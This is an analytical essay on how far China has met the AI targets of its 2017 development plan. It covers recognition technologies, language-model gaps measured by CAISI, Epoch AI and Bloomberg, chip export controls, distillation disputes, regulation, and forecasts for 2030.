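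MIIT's three-year plan, which DigiChina translated, had turned part of this into numbers. By 2020, facial recognition was to be correct more than 90% of the time in complex, moving scenes. Speech recognition in Chinese was to reach an average accuracy of 96%, and translation between Chinese and English 85%. The industry reported early success for speech, at least. China Electronics News' *2020年全国工业和信息化工作会议 特刊* (2019) put Baidu, iFlytek and other main platforms above 97%. That figure comes from a special issue for a national industry conference rather than an independent test, but the claim of strength is believable. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, wrote that the Chinese companies SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk dominated the world facial recognition market between 2020 and 2022. China had also become the largest producer of AI research papers. Many people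 in the party thought China had caught up with the United States in key areas, or even passed it.

They were looking at the wrong areas. In mid-2020 the American company OpenAI released GPT-3, a large language model, which is a system that learns from huge amounts of text to produce new text. It had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The first Chinese language model of that size in iResearch's 2022 list of large models is PanGu-α, from April 2021. By the end of 2021 Chinese laboratories had announced models with more than a trillion parameters, but iResearch doubted their value. It argued that training cost too much for the likely return, that there was too little Chinese text to make the models differ, and that small models already met most customers' needs. These were sensible commercial objections, but they look weak in hindsight.

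OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public on November 30, 2022. According to Singer and Sheehan, ChatGPT showed that Chinese AI had fallen behind despite years of heavy investment. In March 2023, Baidu had a limited, invitation-only rival, Ernie Bot.

ChatGPT came out almost two years after the deadline, so it can't by itself show that China missed the 2020 target. GPT-3 is better evidence because it came out in mid-2020. At the end of that year, China was level or ahead in face and speech recognition but behind in large language models, the field that turned out to matter most. This falls short of being in step overall, though few people in China or the United States would have reached that conclusion at the time.

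### Some technologies in the lead by 2025

The 2025 target for "some" technologies was not demanding. In DigiChina's translation, the 2017 plan already describes China as "leading the world in voice recognition and visual recognition technologies". If that was right, China had met this part of the target eight years early and only had to keep its lead. Someone who doubts the 2017 claim could still accept China's later market position in facial recognition as enough to meet the target.

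R1, a model the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released in January 2025, bears on whether China led in anything newer. It works through a problem step by step before answering, and it is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Singer and Sheehan judged it comparable to the most advanced American models. They wrote that, in the party's eyes, it seemed to show that China had largely closed the gap ChatGPT had revealed.

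However, being comparable does not put China ahead, and Singer and Sheehan had no measurement of the gap when they wrote in July 2025. They also noted that a shortage of advanced chips, which the United States had restricted since October 2022, might delay DeepSeek's next model. The restrictions did little damage at first because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and the American chipmaker Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. China's best claim to a newer lead is probably in open-weight models, including DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen, since the top American companies mostly kept the parameters of their best models private.

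The other half of the target, major breakthroughs in basic theory, looks unmet. Large models everywhere still relied on the Transformer, a design that Google researchers had published in June 2017, a month before China's plan. DeepSeek's training methods were closer to excellent engineering than to new theory, though a generous judge could count them as a breakthrough. The ministry also seems to consider the work unfinished. In December 2026 Wei was still promising to push for breakthroughs in high-end chips and underlying algorithms, both on the plan's 2017 list of weaknesses.

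### How much the plan had to do with it

The plan lists its research priorities in two boxes, one of eight theories and one of eight technologies. The boxes give prominence to swarm intelligence (many people or machines solving a problem together), hybrid intelligence (people and machines combined) and brain-inspired computing. Quantum computing is the last theory listed. Natural language processing, the field that produced ChatGPT, is the last technology, and its entry begins with the analysis of short texts.

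The plan's main text calls for models with "natural language understanding at the core" and for automated text generation. The plan also lists unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from data that nobody has labeled, as language models mostly do. Another item is deep reinforcement learning (深度强化学习), in which a system learns from rewards. Developers later used reinforcement learning to improve models' reasoning. DigiChina translates the phrase as "deep intensive learning", so an English reader could easily miss it. But the plan lists so many items that some were bound to prove relevant.

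The science ministry's major AI project followed the list closely. Its draft call for proposals for 2020, *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020 年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, repeats five of the plan's directions, including swarm and hybrid intelligence. The first topic is neural networks modeled on brain circuits, and the second is spiking neural networks, which imitate the pulses of nerve cells. The call correctly describes the need for many labeled examples as a weakness of AI at the time. OpenAI got around this problem the same year by training a much larger model on ordinary text.

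DeepSeek owed little to any of this. It was a small company connected to the hedge fund High-Flyer and was not on the government's 2017 "national team." The plan may have helped indirectly through the AI degrees it called for, but that is a guess. The state deserves somewhat more credit for earlier Chinese language models, because government-backed institutes such as Pengcheng Laboratory, which built PanGu-α, were among the first to train them.

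The case for the plan is stronger in facial recognition and in the industry's overall growth. Government agencies bought surveillance systems on a large scale, and local officials had the incentives that Sheehan described in 2018. Singer and Sheehan call the plan a "catalyzing force" but point out that it mostly redirected money through existing channels. Governments in China set up an average of 238 venture funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and these funds invested in inland areas that private investors avoided.

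The timing of private investment is weaker evidence that the plan had an effect. China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, but the State Council did not release the plan until July 2017, so some of the increase must have had other causes. On balance, the plan probably made the industry bigger and spread it more widely across the country, but did little to produce the models that brought China back to the frontier.

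### Laws and ethics

The government kept closest to the timetable on ethics and regulation. The plan's 2020 target was to have the first ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas. The ethical norms came on time, in June 2019, when an expert committee connected to MOST issued eight principles for responsible AI. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, dates the first major binding regulation on algorithms to December 31, 2021, a year late. He leaves out local rules, such as those for self-driving cars, which might count as regulations in "some areas".

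By 2025 China was to have a first system of AI laws, norms and policies. It had three main regulations by the middle of 2023:

- The rules on recommendation algorithms, in force from March 2022, let users switch off personalized recommendations and give some protection to workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. They also created a registry where companies must file information about their algorithms.
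- The rules on "deep synthesis", or synthetic media, in force from January 2023, require labels on synthetic content that might mislead people. Regulators finished them five days before ChatGPT came out.
- The interim measures on generative AI came in July 2023. The April draft had demanded that training data and output be "true and accurate", which no chatbot could guarantee, and regulators softened it after scholars and companies objected.

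Further rules on labeling AI-generated content followed in September 2025.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued these rules with other agencies, and none of them is a statute. In 2023 Sheehan expected a national AI law in the years ahead, but he and Singer reported that by July 2025 the government had put it off in favor of gradual changes to the existing rules. China met the target reasonably well without such a law, because the target was only for an "initial" system of laws and regulations.

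The 2025 target also included the ability to assess and control AI 安全, which can mean either "security" or "safety". China had built this ability if the term means control over what AI systems tell the public. Developers must assess their own systems and register them, regulators audit chatbots' answers on politically sensitive subjects, and companies registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 the year before. China had made less progress if the term means protection against dangerous behavior by advanced AI. In July 2024 the party's leadership called for China to "establish" a system for supervising AI safety, which suggests that it didn't think one existed. A national AI safety association and voluntary commitments by sixteen companies followed around the start of 2025.

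The plan correctly anticipated such rules, but it probably didn't cause them. Sheehan traces the algorithm rules to a 2017 party backlash against ByteDance's news apps, whose algorithms were deciding what people read. Fear of deepfakes led to the synthetic media rules. The internet regulator, which had only a marginal role in AI policy during the plan's first years, took the lead on all of them.

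### Schmidt's dates for 2020 and 2025

Eric Schmidt predicted of China that "By 2020 they will have caught up" and "By 2025 they will be better than us." He was right about 2020 for facial and speech recognition but wrong for language models. His 2025 prediction was wrong. Even Singer and Sheehan's favorable account of DeepSeek puts Chinese models level with the best American ones, not ahead.

His own forecast at the same event has held up better. He said China might reach parity within five years but probably would not take the lead. That period ended on November 1, 2022, four weeks before ChatGPT came out.

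## The 2030 goal as it stands in December 2026

The 2030 goal covers theory, technology, applications and China's place as a center of AI innovation. With four years left, China is strongest in applications. Its best language models trail the best American ones by roughly half a year and its chips trail by more. Its standing in theory is hard to judge because nobody measures it directly.

### How far the models trail

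Published estimates of the gap between US and Chinese AI range from about 3% to nine months. The 3% comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm. It found that the gap had averaged 10% to 15% over the preceding year, then fell to 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The gap reached about 3% after DeepSeek released its V4.1 Flash model in September, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, had already put the gap at 2.7% in April, Caixin Global (2026) reported. The two measures must use different tests or methods, since Bloomberg's figure was still 9% in May.

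Other organizations measure the gap in time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). Its method comes from exam design and treats models as students and tasks as questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). On CAISI's scale, every additional 200 points of ability triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

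The individual results show how a gap of a few percent and a lag of many months can both be right:

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Contest mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Contest mathematics | 99% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
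| PortBench (private) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

Both models score close to the maximum in mathematics, so there is almost no room for a gap. They differ much more on harder tests, including two whose questions developers can't easily train on. An average weighted toward the top rows would give a gap of a few percent.

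On the tests DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the result, but it committed to its tests in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores, so its estimate is probably better.

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found a similar lag. Every model at the top of its index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models in 2026 were four months behind the best closed ones. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the Chinese lag had probably shrunk by then.

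The measured lag also depends on how it is defined. Companies release models every few weeks or months, and a Chinese model usually falls between two American ones in capability. The lag looks too short if the Chinese model is matched to the stronger of the two and too long if it is matched to the weaker. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to compare smooth trend lines, as CAISI does.

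A high overall ranking can also hide a weakness. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world for model intelligence in July. The same month, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American study of hacking ability, against an average of 76.2% for top American models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). By contrast, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model works through programming tasks on its own.

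October's 3% figure probably understates how far China trails now. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November of a lag of up to nine months. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The consensus among experts who spoke to VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, was a gap of "about half a year", which remains a fair middle estimate. Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, puts it at two to three months. Even that gap would leave China short of a world-leading level in language models.

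### The dispute over distillation

American officials say Chinese models have come so close to American ones through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

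Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reported that, in talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed US official said Washington saw it as the main reason for the narrower gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither side is neutral, and outsiders can't easily check how much of a model's training data came from a competitor.

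For the 2030 goal, the limits of distillation matter more than the exact share. A company can use distillation to get close to a stronger model cheaply, but it needs other methods to overtake that model. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese laboratories. If the crackdown works and the lag then grows, the American explanation will look stronger.

### Chips

China still has the "fairly large" gap in high-end chips that the State Council admitted in 2017. VandeHei describes Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, as far behind Nvidia despite state help. China had built 42 large computing clusters by March 2026, but Gao Wen, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, said the supply of computing power was still insufficient (Chinese Academy of Engineering, 2026).

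The US export controls that began in October 2022 now cover the machines that make advanced chips as well as the chips themselves. The Trump administration later loosened the controls by allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, as Arcesati noted in *China's next five-year bet on AI* for MERICS. She found Xi Jinping unenthusiastic about this because self-reliance remained the priority. The Chinese government reportedly planned up to 500 billion yuan in additional chip subsidies. Officials were also settling on a mix of chips, with data centers using foreign ones for the most advanced work while Huawei and others catch up.

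Several comments in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection on the new Five-Year Plan, describe how the controls have changed Chinese policy. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues that the state can do little more to speed up chip research, so it is trying to waste less of what it has. It wants to pool computing power nationally, stop local officials from building data centers that nobody needs, and move organizations onto large public clouds. China's rate of cloud use is about 28%, compared with roughly 60% in the United States.

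Charles Sun of Yale describes the incentives to buy Chinese products. The finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and some data centers that use Chinese AI chips have reportedly had their power costs cut by up to half. Alibaba has shipped hundreds of thousands of its own chips, and Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei's chips before the Five-Year Plan was final. Sun leaves open whether the subsidized technology is any good.

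The controls have therefore kept Chinese developers short of computing power while giving Chinese chipmakers more customers. It is uncertain how much of the models' lag the controls explain, because Chinese chipmakers were already far behind when the controls began. China's electricity supply partly offsets the shortage. VandeHei cites an estimate that China will add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over five years.

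### Applications

China's best claim to lead the world in AI is in putting it to use. More than half of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 went to China, VandeHei reports, and the Chinese company DJI has over 70% of the global drone market. In DigiChina's forum, the law professor Angela Zhang says there are robotaxis in more than 20 Chinese cities, while American authorities have allowed commercial services in only six. She credits Chinese regulators, who set up trial zones early and worked out rules on liability and insurance as they went.

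AI use in ordinary companies is less impressive. The industry ministry put the share of larger manufacturers using AI at over 30% in December 2026, but Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026) reports that it was already over 30% at the end of 2025.

Chinese models have also spread abroad, mostly because they are cheap and open-weight. In the 30 days to October 7, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among many companies' models. It processed about 85 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. OpenRouter usage is a good measure of what price-conscious developers choose, but it leaves out people who use ChatGPT or buy directly from a laboratory.

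How much cheaper Chinese models are depends on the comparison. *Red Lines* (2026), a CNAS report, found them up to 17 times cheaper than similar American models on OpenRouter and other platforms. CAISI compared the full cost of solving a task with V4 Pro and with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53% below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% above it.

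Some American companies use Chinese open-weight models. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs called the trend a security risk that would take years to reverse. They wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and to build up American open models as an alternative.

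The State Council complained in 2017 that China had no product ecosystems with international influence. The country has made more progress on that than on chips. But developers can run an open-weight model without paying the company that trained it, so this kind of influence doesn't necessarily bring in much money.

### Theory and the innovation center

Research papers are the nearest thing to a measure of theory. China leads in AI publications and has 41% of the top papers, according to Caixin Global's account of the AI Index. This shows that other researchers take Chinese work seriously, but not that the work is theoretical, since a very popular engineering paper would count just as much.

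Ben Murphy, who manages translations at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sees a related problem. State universities and institutes make a much larger share of scientific breakthroughs in China than in the United States, where companies do more of the research, and Chinese companies often fail to adopt the results. Murphy reads the new Five-Year Plan's emphasis on companies as a tacit admission that the problem is getting worse.

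Whether China has become the center that the 2017 plan describes depends on the translation. China's 30 notable models in the AI Index, against 50 American ones, are far more than "a major" center would require but too few for "the primary" one. The gap in investment is wider. The index put American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion, while Chinese AI companies received $8.6 billion from investors in 2024, down from about $25 billion in 2021. The Chinese figures come from Sheehan's *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, which uses a different data provider, so the ratio is rough. They also leave out much of what the state and the big technology companies spend.

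### The AI+ initiative and the 15th Five-Year Plan

The government has restated its aims twice since 2025, with more emphasis on using AI than on leading in it. In August 2025 the State Council published its AI+ initiative, which covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It calls for AI devices, applications and agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to exceed 70% "penetration" by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for China to enter a new stage as an "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035. Sheehan notes that there is little in the document about frontier models. He and Arcesati treat the percentages as signals to officials and companies rather than as precisely measurable targets.

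American readers have simplified the 90% figure much as they simplified the dates in 2017. VandeHei describes the goal as integrating AI "across 90% of the economy", and Singer (2025) is titled *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*. The State Council's figure is for the penetration of devices, agents and applications. Officials might be able to declare success if nearly everyone had a phone with an AI assistant, even if most factories worked as before.

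Singer argued that the plan would fall short because funding had become scarce. By his figures, venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in early 2025, and local governments were too indebted to make up the difference. He also thought AI was harder to spread than the mobile payments and delivery apps of the 2010s, which already worked when investors began funding them. A hospital needs months or years to fit a chatbot to its procedures, its existing systems and the law.

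The funding argument has weakened. Sheehan's data showed 2025 investment roughly on course to match 2024, so it was low but had not halved. Since then, several Chinese chip and model companies have gone public, and Paul Triolo reported in DigiChina's forum that some big banks were aiming for about 30% growth in lending to innovative firms. The argument about integration still looks strong, especially since the official figure for use among manufacturers has not changed. Sheehan's optimistic case is that rich cities such as Shenzhen and Shanghai can solve the problems first and private companies will then copy them. Arcesati suggests judging the result by output per worker in each industry, which would be a much better test than penetration.

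In March 2026, the government released the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030, the target year of the 2017 goal. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan, and concluded that AI had gone from "a sideshow" to a key part of the government's ambitions. Triolo, who had helped translate the 2017 plan, called it "the organizing logic for a broad industrial transformation". But in *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, a commentary for Caixin, Chen (2026) found the tone "remarkably subdued" for a country that had seven of the world's 28 smartest language models.

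These readings can be reconciled. Triolo and Chorzempa described how widely the planners want to use AI, while Chen compared the plan's tone with the success of China's model companies. The writer Johanna Costigan notes that the planners only encourage "exploration" of paths toward general-purpose AI, the goal that American laboratories talk about most, and that the government's annual work report for 2026 leaves it out. The plan gives a central place to AI as a tool for industry, but not to a race to build the most powerful model.

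Officials have renewed one number from 2017. On March 6, 2026, Zheng Shanjie, head of the National Development and Reform Commission, said that AI-related industries would be worth more than 10 trillion yuan by the end of 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026). The amount and deadline match the 2017 target for related industries. No ministry seems to have published a running total for that target. Ma (2026), in *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030*, reported that an institute under the industry ministry has forecast 12.6 trillion yuan by 2030 for the "core industries for smart economy". That is more than ten times the official size of the core AI industry in 2025, so the institute's category is evidently much broader.

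### Forecasts for 2030

In May 2025 the security company Recorded Future (2025) judged that China was unlikely to take a lasting lead over the United States in AI by 2030. It looked at funding, regulation, talent, the spread of AI, model performance and computing power, and found that China trailed or had no clear lead.

Bloomberg Intelligence published a more favorable forecast on October 28, 2026. Its analysts under Francis Chan expected China to lead in 8 of 17 key industries by the end of 2030, including large language models, and to be at least competitive in the rest. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported the forecast under the title *彭博行业研究：中国AI大模型将在2030年引领全球* (2026), a headline that translates as "Bloomberg Intelligence: China's large AI models will lead the world in 2030."

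Chan's team made a less sweeping forecast than the headline suggests. They expected the United States and China to lead in AI jointly, with neither likely to dominate overall, which is very different from Eric Schmidt's prediction for the same year. They thought American models might keep a slight edge at the frontier and that China would do best in low-cost applications. They also expected China to narrow the gap in chips without becoming self-sufficient. A second Phoenix article, 凤凰网's *美媒最新研究报告称2030年中国将在8大关键产业领先全球* (2026), adds that Chinese AI companies would not make profits until their price war eased.

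It is odd to forecast that China will lead in language models while the best ones may still be American. The analysts may have considered cost and use as well as ability. By that definition, China could plausibly lead by 2030, and it arguably already does on OpenRouter. If leading means having the most capable model, China would have to close a gap that has never been under four months on Epoch's index, probably with worse chips than its competitors.
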